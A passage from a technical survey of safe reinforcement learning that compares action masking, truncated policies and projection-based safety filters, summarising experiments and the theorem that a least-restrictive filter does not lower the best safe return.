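Many algorithms first subtract the state's average return from each action's return. If that average is exact, the error in this example disappears, but in practice it is an estimate. The untruncated formula can also make PPO, the algorithm used with these masks, stop too early. PPO reuses the same actions for several updates and stops making an action more probable once its probability has risen by a set amount, such as 10%. If the mean in the example moves from 0 to 0.5, the untruncated formula gives a 45% increase in the probability of an action of 1. But Z has grown from 0.50 to 0.69, so the true increase is only 5%.

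In 2024, Stolz and colleagues treated Z as a constant because they couldn't compute its gradient for zonotopes. They suggest this may explain why the distributional mask learned slightly less well than the others.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025), estimates Z from two boxes, one inside the safe set and one around it. Z is easy to compute for a box because it is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. With two controls, the inner box gets a weight of 3/4 and the outer box 1/4. If a policy spread its probability evenly over the drone's square, the boxes would have probabilities of 1% and 100%, so the estimate for the strip would be about 26%, compared with the true 19%. The method can also cover separate safe ranges with several boxes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially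 with the number of controls. On three benchmark tasks, accurate estimates significantly improved performance over the untruncated formulas.

### The masks on four tasks

The 2024 experiments used PPO with ten random seeds per method. In Seeker, a point had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle, and the reward was +100 for arriving and −100 for a collision. Two simulated quadrotors, one confined to a vertical plane, each had to hover at a target. Walker2D, a two-legged robot with six joint controls, had a cap on total motor power, and exceeding it ended the episode. The comparison also included an agent that replaced each forbidden action with a random allowed one.

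| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed share of all actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Return: no mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Return: random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Return: ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Return: generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Return: distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

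The masked agents earned higher returns than the unmasked agent in every environment. This doesn't show that the constraints didn't reduce return, since the unmasked agent lost 100 points for a collision in Seeker and could hardly learn in Walker2D because its episodes kept ending.

A separate run on Walker2D gives a better idea of how much return is lost. With the power cap not enforced, ordinary PPO reached an average return of 2,178, and only 0.05% of its actions were within the cap. With the ray mask, every action was within the cap and the average return was 11% lower. Both standard deviations were about 1,000 or more, so even that difference could be due to chance.

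The generator mask probably did worse than the ray mask on Walker2D because the policy had to output 36 numbers to control six joints. In initial tests with 12 numbers and a smaller allowed set, the generator mask did better. Training took about 0.35 hours without a mask, 0.56 with the generator mask and 0.96 with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours, mostly because of its random walk, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

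### Masking compared with correcting the action afterwards

An earlier comparison was less favourable to masking. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested it against two methods that change an unsafe action after the policy has proposed it. These were replacement, which substitutes a random safe action, and projection, which substitutes the nearest safe one. All three methods used the same set of safe states, computed from a model of the system with bounded disturbances.

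On an inverted pendulum, most variants earned about the same. The differences were larger on a 2D quadrotor. These are average returns in testing for three of the five algorithms, without any extra penalty for proposing unsafe actions:

| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, fixed list of actions | TD3, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
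| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The safe methods had no violations. The two unprotected agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% and 95% and the lowest returns, so the safe methods did better on both measures there. The unprotected agent with a fixed list of actions had no violations in testing and the highest return in its column. In that case the safety mechanisms reduced return somewhat without preventing any violations in testing, although they still provided a guarantee during training.

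Replacement did best on average over all five algorithms, though masking had the highest return with TD3. For continuous actions, much of masking's difficulty probably comes from the simple mask used in this study, which requires the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full action range. If the full range is −1 to 1 and the safe actions run from −0.2 to 1, the largest such box runs from −0.2 to 0.2. It leaves out two thirds of the safe actions, all those above 0.2. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the agent too conservative. Projection lost return because it tends to leave the system near the edge of the safe region, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step.

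The 2024 results support the view that the box was the problem. On a quadrotor whose two rotors jointly control its lift and rotation, a box often couldn't represent the safe actions at all. With more flexible shapes, masking did about as well as random replacement on both quadrotors and much better on Seeker and Walker2D. The authors suggest that masking does better when the safe set is not too small. That fits the quadrotors and Seeker but not Walker2D, where only 8% of actions were allowed and the ray mask achieved eight times the return of replacement.

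### Truncated policies with a convergence guarantee

Standard proofs that policy gradient methods converge assume that the agent executes the actions its policy chose. Methods that project unsafe actions onto the safe set after sampling violate this assumption and can lose the convergence guarantee. *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma et al., 2024) keeps the guarantee by truncating the policy to the safe actions before sampling, so that the agent executes the action it sampled.

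Their gradient includes the normalising constant. To estimate this constant, they sample actions uniformly from the safe set, average the original policy's probability density at those points, and multiply by the set's volume. They prove that training converges while every executed action stays safe. The proof assumes that the safe set is known in every state and that its volume never falls below a positive minimum, so the agent can't reach a state with no safe action.

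The experiments tested a special case on an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter that had to avoid obstacles. The policy used Beta distributions, whose limited range can fit within the safe limits in each state. On the quadcopter task, the method outperformed a safety filter that corrected actions after the policy chose them.

In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) object that restricting the search to truncated policies can exclude the best policy, and that Suttle and colleagues never quantified the loss. As with other ways of discarding actions, the objection is strongest when the constraint is a cost budget rather than a zero-violation rule, as in Mestres and colleagues' work.

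A policy that has to keep some randomness can lose return even under a zero-violation rule. Suppose a right turn of size u has a return of 1 − u², and only turns of at least 0.3 are safe. The best safe turn is then 0.3, with a return of 0.91. If the policy samples from a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, truncated to the safe turns, the average return is 0.85, because the remaining randomness can only make the turn sharper than necessary. Moving the mean to 0, well inside the unsafe range, raises the average to 0.89, because the safe part of the curve is then more concentrated near 0.3.

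Correct training can therefore move the policy towards unsafe actions that the agent will never execute. In this example, the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs rises from 2 to about 740. Stolz and colleagues' 2025 method limits the delay by switching to the random walk after a fixed number of rejected draws. If the set of safe actions is convex and well-proportioned, the walk's computing time has a known upper limit, no matter how rarely the original policy proposes a safe action.

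## Replacing unsafe actions with safe ones

A safety filter can replace unsafe actions after the policy proposes them, instead of masking them. The most common method is projection, which picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one.

### Finding the nearest safe action

Projection solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If the policy proposes action u in state x, the filter looks for the action v that would

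minimise ½‖v − u‖² subject to s(x, v) ≤ 0

Here ‖v − u‖ is the straight-line distance between actions v and u, and s(x, v) is zero or less exactly when v is safe. A safe proposal is its own nearest safe action, so the filter does not change it.

For example, the drone tips over if its two rotor controls differ by more than 0.2. If the policy proposes (0.7, 0.1), the difference is 0.6, which is 0.4 too much. The smallest change that fixes this is to lower the first control by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, so the drone executes (0.5, 0.3). Lowering only the first control to 0.3 would also be safe, but it would move the action by 0.4 instead of 0.28.

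A single linear rule like this doesn't need a search. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a formula for it. If the rule is a · v ≥ b, an unsafe u becomes

u + ((b − a · u) / ‖a‖²) a

For the drone, a = (−1, 1) and b = −0.2. The proposal gives a · u = −0.6, so the fraction is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 and the correction is (−0.2, 0.2), as before. With many rules, or rules about where the drone will be several steps later, the filter needs a numerical solver.

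The nearest safe action is unique if the safe set is convex, but may not be otherwise. For the robot facing a forbidden patch, driving straight ahead is equally far from a safe left turn and a safe right turn, so projection does not determine which turn to choose.

### Inside the environment or inside the policy

A learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. It then records its proposed action with the reward and next state that followed, as if the robot had executed that action. The reward critic scores proposed actions, including unsafe ones, and the learning algorithm stays the same.

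Alternatively, the filter can be the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and training passes gradients back through the projection. This requires differentiating the solution to the optimisation problem, which adds computation to every update.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements. It proves that the best achievable return is the same in both, because the policy can itself propose any safe action the filter can output. The arrangements differ in how easily training finds a good policy.

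For some algorithms, such as A2C, the position of the filter doesn't affect the updates. A2C samples its actions from a stochastic policy and learns the value of states, not of actions. It makes a proposal more probable if the rewards that follow it exceed the estimate for the state. The proposals, rewards and states are the same wherever the filter sits, so two copies of A2C that start with the same networks and see the same data always make identical updates. The update uses the ordinary probability of the proposal and doesn't need the normalising constant of a truncated policy, because the agent drew the proposal from the untruncated one.

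The placement does matter for TD3, whose policy computes a single action for each state and improves by following the critic's gradient with respect to that action.

### Action aliasing

The unsafe proposals (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1) are all replaced with the safe action (0.5, 0.3). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. All three proposals lead to the same reward and the same next state, so the agent cannot tell that the first was nearly safe and the last was far from safe.

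Suppose the best action in this state is (0.4, 0.4), which is safe, and the critic scores an executed action (v₁, v₂) as −(v₁ − 0.4)² − (v₂ − 0.4)². The policy proposes (0.7, 0.1) and the drone executes (0.5, 0.3). The critic's gradient at the executed action is (−0.2, 0.2), which correctly points toward less power on the first rotor and more on the second.

When the filter is part of the policy, this gradient has to pass back through the projection. A small increase in either proposed control raises both executed controls by half as much, because the filter keeps their difference at 0.2. The gradient for each proposed control is therefore half of −0.2 plus half of 0.2, which is zero, so the policy stays at (0.7, 0.1) and never reaches the better action. Projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, which here is the whole gradient. At a corner,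 where several rules apply at once, the gradient can vanish in every direction.

With the filter in the environment, the critic scores the proposals themselves. A perfect critic would give all three the same score, so its gradient along that line would also be zero. But a neural network rarely fits a flat region exactly, and the remaining slope may be enough to move the policy back to the safe set. Errors in the critic can therefore offset the aliasing in this version, but aliasing always affects the version with the filter inside the policy.

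### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy is to subtract w‖u − v‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, v is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalties for the three aliased proposals are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32, so the critic's estimates can again reflect which proposal is closest to being safe.

When the filter is inside the policy, a reward penalty doesn't restore the gradient, because the projection, not the critic, blocks it. One alternative adds the squared distance from the proposed action to the safe set directly to the policy's training objective. This pulls the proposal towards the safe set, but the pull stops at the boundary, where the distance reaches zero. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future penalties from the unfiltered proposal. Its gradient bypasses the projection and can move the policy into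 the interior of the safe set.

They tested these methods on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a two-rotor drone, moving a point called Seeker to a goal behind obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. The table gives TD3's average test return over seven training runs. The last three return columns use the best of four penalty weights. The time column compares the versions with the filter inside the policy to the plain version with the filter in the environment.

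| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, distance term | Policy, penalty critic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5–6× |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9–12× |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 | about 4× |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 | about 12× |

Putting the filter inside the policy was clearly worse on three tasks without a remedy, partly because some training runs never converged, but it had the highest average on three tasks when a remedy was added. The distance term did best on Seeker, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, and the penalty critic did better on the other three tasks. However, the spreads are wide, and the results slightly overstate the benefit of every remedy because its weight was chosen after the results were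 known.

A badly chosen penalty weight can do more harm than aliasing. On the pendulum, TD3 with the filter in the environment rarely needed correcting, yet a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C on Seeker, the same weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100. However, a weight of 0.5 raised A2C's return on the pendulum from −177 to −25.

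In principle, the penalty need not reduce a deterministic policy's return, since the policy can propose the boundary action itself and avoid the correction. A policy with random variation has to keep some distance from the boundary to avoid corrections, which lowers its return when the best route runs along the boundary.

The reward penalty adds almost no computing time, so a filter in the environment is a reasonable default. A filter inside the policy makes sense when the extra return justifies training for several times as long.

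### Chattering

If the filter is added only after training, the policy may keep triggering it. A drone may steer towards a forbidden area, get pushed back, and immediately steer towards it again. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) call the resulting jerky, inefficient motion "chattering".

The experiment used a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, which had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the whole path without leaving that area. It earned a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum return of 250.

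The filter planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. It searched for control sequences that would obey the constraints despite a bounded error in its model and end in a region where a backup controller could keep the drone safe. From these, it chose one whose first control was as close as possible to the proposed one.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed training in three ways. They kept the filter on, subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. They compared this with ordinary training, with and without a fixed penalty for each constraint violation:

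| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of controls, with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

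Adding the filter to the ordinary policy lowered its return by about 22 points. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of them, so most of the loss occurred because the policy had been trained without the filter, not because of the constraints. The rate of change of the controls, which measures chattering, also fell by more than half.

However, a simple violation penalty brought the return to within 2% of the best filtered policy's and left less chattering than α = 1 did. Violations during training differed much more, falling from two thirds of all steps to about one in 450. The remaining violations occurred because the constraints were deliberately softened so that the solver could find a solution at every step. None of the policies violated a constraint in testing with the filter on.

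Filtered training needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long, so in a fast simulator it would take about twice the computing time to reach that return. The smaller number of steps matters more on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and may cause damage.

The team also trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie. The ordinary policy scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, one trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the filtered policy with α = 1 scored 316.1. The policy trained with the penalty again flew more smoothly than the filtered policy with α = 1. In the simulator, it violated constraints in 14.3% of training steps, compared with 6.3% for the filtered policy with α = 1 and 2.7% with α = 10.

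### SEditor: a learned replacement

Projection requires a mathematical description of the safe set. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) use a second neural network instead. In their method, SEditor, a task policy proposes an action to maximise return, and an editor policy adds a correction. If actions run from −1 to 1, the executed action is the proposal plus twice the editor's output, clipped to that range. The factor of two lets the editor turn any proposal into any other action.

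The editor learns from a safety critic, so it can intervene well before a violation. It also tries to preserve return. For a proposal u and an edited action v, its loss includes

max(0, Q(u) − Q(v))

where Q is the reward critic's estimate. Suppose the proposal has an estimated return of 10 and two equally safe edits, both the same distance away, have estimates of 9 and 4. Projection has no preference between them, but SEditor's losses are 1 and 6, so the editor learns to choose the first. The balance between this loss and safety depends on a Lagrangian weight, so SEditor provides no guarantee about single actions. It also has to learn what is dangerous from its own violations.

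Yu and colleagues set a target of one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual Safety Gym budget. They tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks with Point and Car robots and on two car-racing tasks, with nine seeds each. They gave the robots better distance sensors because the standard ones detect only the centres of obstacles.

Each method's score is the product of two ratios. The first is the target violation rate divided by the actual rate, capped at 1. The second is the method's success rate or return divided by that of unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic. SEditor averaged 1.10 over the 14 tasks. The best alternative, a Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic with a policy network twice the normal size, averaged 0.67. On four of the Car tasks, SEditor violated constraints up to 200 times less often than unconstrained Soft Actor-Critic, with similar success rates.

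The advantage depended heavily on the task. On PointPush2, where the robot has to push a box past obstacles, SEditor scored 1.78 and the Lagrangian method 0.37. On PointGoal1, both scored 1.00. A score above 1 means that SEditor did better than the agent without constraints, so that agent's result is a poor estimate of the best possible return. On the racetrack with obstacles, SEditor scored 0.57 and was the only method that met the violation target, so its score implies that it gave up roughly 40% of the unconstrained return.

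Measuring the editor's changes by distance instead of lost return made little difference in Safety Gym but stopped almost all learning on the racetrack with obstacles. An editor that replaced the whole action did worse in Safety Gym than one that added a correction. Most proposed actions there are already safe, and an additive editor only has to learn to output zero for them.

The violation rate sometimes rose above the target during training. Yu and colleagues note that neural networks can forget what they learned earlier about safety as they learn more, and that confirming a very low violation rate takes many samples.

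### Can a filtered agent learn to be safe by itself?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Learn With Imagination* that an agent cannot learn to avoid danger if filtering during training keeps it from ever experiencing any. The drone results support this objection. When the filter was removed, the return fell from 214 to 31 with α = 1. It stayed at 211 with α = 10, but even that policy violated constraints.

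Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on after training. This answers the objection if the filter can always run. But some filters need an accurate simulator, a fast solver or precise measurements of the robot's position, which may be available only during training.

### Charging for violations that never happened

In S-3PO, Sun and colleagues keep the filter on during training but assign the policy a cost for the danger its proposed actions would have caused. A danger index φ combines the distance to an obstacle with how fast the robot is approaching it. At each step, a simulator predicts the next state for both the proposed action and the filtered one, and the difference between the two values of φ is the "imaginary cost". If the proposed action would lead to φ = 0.3 and the filtered action leads to φ = −0.1, the policy receives a cost of 0.4, although nothing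 dangerous happened.

The size of a correction doesn't always reflect the danger, because a tiny steering change may prevent a crash and a large one may make little difference. In a test with four hazards, imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

Instead of constraining every step separately, S-3PO requires the largest imaginary cost in an episode to be zero or less on average. Sun and colleagues prove that a policy stays safe from a given safe start without the filter if and only if it never incurs imaginary cost from that start. When it incurs none, the filter never changes its actions, so the robot follows the same path with or without the filter. But training controls only the average, and the proof assumes an exact simulator and an environment without randomness.

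They trained each agent for 6 million steps, or 7.5 million on the Walker task, and tested it without the filter. The comparison agent used the same filter in training but paid no imaginary cost. Costs are per episode, and each figure is an average of only two seeds:

| Task | Filter only: return / cost | S-3PO: return / cost | Corrections per 100 training steps: filter only / S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
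| Point, 1 hazard | 2.51 / 0.00 | 2.42 / 0.00 | 27.1 / 2.9 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 2.59 / 0.09 | 2.42 / 0.17 | 34.3 / 3.4 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.62 / 0.69 | 2.03 / 0.01 | 35.2 / 2.3 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 2.58 / 0.26 | 2.60 / 0.03 | 12.4 / 3.8 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 2.65 / 0.38 | 2.20 / 0.00 | 2.8 / 0.01 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 2.64 / 0.35 | 2.61 / 0.34 | 3.2 / 3.2 |

With the Point robot, imaginary cost cut the number of corrections by about 90% or more. It nearly eliminated the cost on the eight-pillar and Ant tasks, but lowered the return by 22% and 17%, respectively. With eight hazards, S-3PO did slightly worse than the comparison agent on both measures, though two seeds are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

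Walker, a two-legged robot, hardly improved. Its average cost in training was 0.27 even with the filter on, so the filter wasn't working properly, and a policy can't learn much about safety from a filter that fails to detect or prevent danger. The filter's guarantee assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration within its limits, which probably isn't true of a robot that has to keep its balance.

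### A humanoid that runs without its filter

CBF-RL filters the policy's actions during training and adds a reward term that penalises unsafe proposals. "CBF" stands for control barrier function, a safety margin with a limit on how fast it may shrink. If the limit is 100% of the remaining margin per second, a robot half a metre from an obstacle can approach it at 0.5 metres per second, but a robot 10 centimetres away can approach at only 0.1 metres per second. The margin therefore never reaches zero in continuous time. Yang and colleagues prove that a simulator working in discrete steps can overshoot this limit, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The limit is a single linear rule on velocity, so the projection formula applies and the filter adds little computation, even with 4,096 simulated robots training at once.

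The reward term has two parts. The first grows with how much the proposed action breaks the rule. The second depends on the distance between the proposed action and the filtered action, and is at most 1 before scaling.

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on a point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
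|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent that had never had one, which is strong evidence for the objection. Adding the reward term largely solved the problem, but the reward term alone did almost as well, so the policy seems to have learned safety mainly from its penalty. The filter prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It also helped a little when random disturbances affected the robot's motion: the filter and reward term together succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

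Even the best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it, so a designer who can keep the filter running still has a good reason to.

The same approach worked on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, after training entirely in simulation. Without a filter, the robot steered around obstacles it located with a camera, even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs using only measurements of its own joints and movement. On steps 30 centimetres high, a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down. These demonstrations didn't measure how often the humanoid would collide or fall without a filter.

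## When filtering need not lower the best achievable return

Filtering lowers the return in some experiments and raises it in others, because several effects are mixed together. These invented returns separate them:

| Policy | Return | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without constraints | 100 | |
| Best safe policy | 80 | 20, the price of the constraint |
| Best policy the filter permits | 72 | 8, the filter's excess caution |
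| Policy the agent actually learns | 70 | 2, the learning shortfall |

No safe method can avoid the loss in return caused by the constraint itself. The loss from excess caution occurs because the filter blocks actions that are safe. The learning shortfall is the return the agent misses because training ended too soon or got stuck.

An agent without a filter also has a learning shortfall, which is 10 if it learns a policy worth 90 in the same number of steps. Filtering then lowers the best achievable return by 28, through the constraint and the excess caution, but reduces the learning shortfall by 8, so the return falls by 20, from 90 to 70. If the unfiltered agent had reached only 65, the filtered agent would have had the higher return, even though its filter rules out every policy worth more than 72. The difference in return between two trained agents is therefore a poor measure of how much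 return the filter has put out of reach.

### The view that filtering hinders learning

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, argued that projection can disrupt learning because it changes the action after the learner has chosen it. Their clearest case is Q-learning. The agent learns the value of the safe actions it executes and picks the action with the highest estimated value. The filter then moves that action to the nearest safe one, which may not be the best safe action.

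Suppose the estimated return of two controls is 10 − (u₁ − 1)² − 9(u₂ − 1)², and an action is safe if u₁ + u₂ is at most 1. The highest estimate is at (1, 1), which is unsafe. Projection changes this action to (0.5, 0.5), which has an estimated return of 7.5. The best safe action is (0.1, 0.9), with an estimated return of 9.1, because a deviation from 1 in the second control lowers the estimate nine times as much as the same deviation in the first.

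For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend searching only the safe set for the highest estimate, as the constrained update does. For policy networks, they show that ignoring the projection generally biases the update, and they derive corrections. If the policy is random, for example, the update should combine the probability of the proposed action with the estimated advantage of the executed one. They did not conclude that the loss in return is unavoidable, and they did not investigate how large it is without these corrections.

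Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) made a related objection to safety filters (also called shields) that use rejection sampling in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. The usual update leaves out the normalising constant, so the agent can fail to find the best policy even with perfect information about safety.

Their alternative multiplies each action's probability by its chance of being safe, rescales the results to add up to 1, and trains the policy through this calculation. In one of their examples, a car has an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating has a 28% chance of being safe. If the policy accelerates 50% of the time and its other actions are completely safe, the shield reduces that to 22%.

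They compared the two kinds of shield on two grid games and a car-racing game, with a fixed list of actions, 600,000 training steps and five seeds. With perfect sensors, their method earned 4.8% more return than the rejection shield and had 25.7% fewer violations. The faulty update may not explain all of the difference, because their method also penalised unsafe policies. In the racing game, moreover, the sensors did not account for the car's momentum, and the rejection shield caused 18% more violations than no shield.

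Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, objected to filters that designers build before training and never change. In a cruise-control task, an agent had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent with a fixed filter slowed down earliest, while one whose filter changed during training closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash. On four of the ten tasks tested, the changing filter led to better performance, with a very large difference on two, which is evidence that the fixed filter was too cautious.

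Anderson and colleagues also noted that filtering may impair learning. When the fallback takes over, the executed action doesn't depend on the neural network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. Their bound on lost performance grows with the probability that the fallback takes over.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, raised a similar concern about another group's filter. They suggested that, because the agent and the filter worked separately, the agent might keep pushing against the constraint and oscillate. They did not test this, but it later happened with the chattering drone.

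### The least-restrictive filter

Hoping to keep safety and learning separate, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield that intervenes only when an action could endanger safety and otherwise lets the agent follow any policy. They compute the shield from a simplified model of the environment, which has to be conservative.

Suppose such a model records the distance to an obstacle only in bands of 5 metres. The car travelling at 80 km/h can safely hold its speed for another tenth of a second at 34 metres but not at 32. Both distances fall in the same band, so the shield has to forbid holding speed anywhere from 30 to 35 metres.

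Oh and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by defining the filter on the environment itself. Their paper first appeared in October 2025 and was published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

Oh and colleagues start from the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. With a finite number of states, one could find this set by starting with every non-failure state and deleting those in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion may leave another state without a safe action, so the process repeats until nothing changes. Oh and colleagues prove that every policy starting from a non-failure state outside this set has some chance of failing.

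A least-restrictive filter, which they also call a perfect filter, follows two rules in every state of this set:

- If the proposed action is safe, the agent executes it unchanged.
- If the proposed action is unsafe, the agent executes some safe action instead.

The agent trains in a filtered decision process, which treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent needs no information about the filter.

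### Safety, convergence and optimality

Oh and colleagues prove three claims about this process:

1. If every training episode starts in the safe set, the agent never leaves it, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however bad its current policy is.
2. If an algorithm converges in ordinary decision processes with fixed rules, discounting and bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered one.
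3. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

In the invented example, a least-restrictive filter removes the excess caution, so the best policy it permits earns 80 instead of 72. An agent that falls 2 points short of this earns 78. The constraint itself still lowers the best achievable return by 20 points. When Oh and colleagues conclude that filtering need not reduce performance, they are comparing the filtered agent with the best safe policy, not the best unconstrained one.

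The filter also enforces a zero-violation rule. If the actual requirement were a cost budget that allowed a policy with a return of 88, the filter would still limit the agent to 80.

The proof shows that the best return in the filtered process equals the return of the best safe policy. Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the agent can still earn that return. The filter makes every other policy safe by replacing its unsafe actions, so the agent can't earn more.

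The formal proof applies this argument to one step at a time. If φ(s, a) is the action that the agent executes after proposing a, the best value of a state in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of (r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)])

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. For the best safe policy, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of (r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)])

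Suppose a car can brake hard, which is worth 5, or brake gently, which is worth 8. It can also hold its speed, but this is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with hard braking. The three proposals are therefore worth 5, 8 and 5, and their highest value is 8, the same as for the two safe actions alone. The two equations give the same result in every state, whatever values the next states have. As in the proof for RECREG, applying either equation shrinks the difference between any two sets of values by a factor of γ, so both have the same single solution.

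The best return doesn't depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. If the filter replaced holding speed with gentle braking, the highest value would still be 8. The choice does affect how much reward the agent collects during training, since it collects little if the fallback always stops the car.

The proof would also work for some mechanisms that change safe actions, as long as at least one proposal produces each safe action. The ray mask, for example, moves actions that were already safe, but the agent can still take every safe action, so the mask doesn't lower the best achievable return either.

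The convergence claim relies on existing proofs, such as those for tabular Q-learning, and their conditions on step sizes and exploration must still hold with the filter on. An algorithm that can settle on a mediocre policy without a filter can still do so with one. The theorem does not bound training time, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. Action aliasing, where several proposed actions lead to the same executed action, can still slow or stall a policy network's training.

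### Does the theorem refute the earlier objections?

Oh and colleagues call the idea that filtering limits performance a common misconception, citing papers by Gros, Anderson, Yang, Koller and their co-authors. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because most of the objections in those papers concern situations that the theorem excludes.

In the Q-learning example with two controls, the agent loses return because it learns only about the actions it executes and then guesses the value of (1, 1). In the filtered process, it records the proposal (1, 1) with the result of executing (0.5, 0.5), so it learns that this proposal is worth 7.5 and chooses (0.1, 0.9), which is still worth 9.1. Gros and colleagues are therefore right when the agent learns only about executed actions, while Oh and colleagues are right when it learns the values of its proposals.

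The theorem also does not cover the rejection shields that Yang and colleagues criticised. These shields replace an unsafe proposal with an action drawn from the current policy, so the replacement changes as the policy does, whereas a least-restrictive filter always turns the same proposal in the same state into the same action. The evidence from Anderson and colleagues concerns filters that block too much, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

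### When an assumption fails

The theorem requires an exact filter, a safe start, fixed dynamics and the same filter after training. In practice, filters are often too strict, which again makes the agent more cautious than necessary. But if a filter keeps the agent within a smaller set of states and leaves every action that stays there unchanged, the same proof shows that the agent can reach the best return available within that set, which is 72 in the example.

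A filter that misses some unsafe actions breaks the safety guarantee instead. The agent's return may then exceed 80, because policy improvement favours high-return actions that the filter wrongly allows. An unusually high return under a learned filter can therefore mean that the filter is missing unsafe actions.

Yang and colleagues tested rejection shields that needed yes-or-no sensor readings, so the shields treated a 40% chance of fire in the next square as no fire. Their probabilistic method used the percentages directly. Even with sensors that were more than 99% accurate, it had 24.5% fewer violations than the rejection shield and earned 6.5% more return.

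Oh and colleagues also assume that the agent can stay safe forever from at least one state, which arbitrarily large disturbances can rule out.

The safe start matters because a filter can't prevent a violation that is already unavoidable. At 29.8 metres from the obstacle, the car has no safe action, so the rules for a least-restrictive filter don't apply. There is also no best safe policy to compare the return with, so the split into three parts doesn't make sense. Researchers can choose where episodes start in a simulator, but somebody may push a real robot into a state with no safe action.

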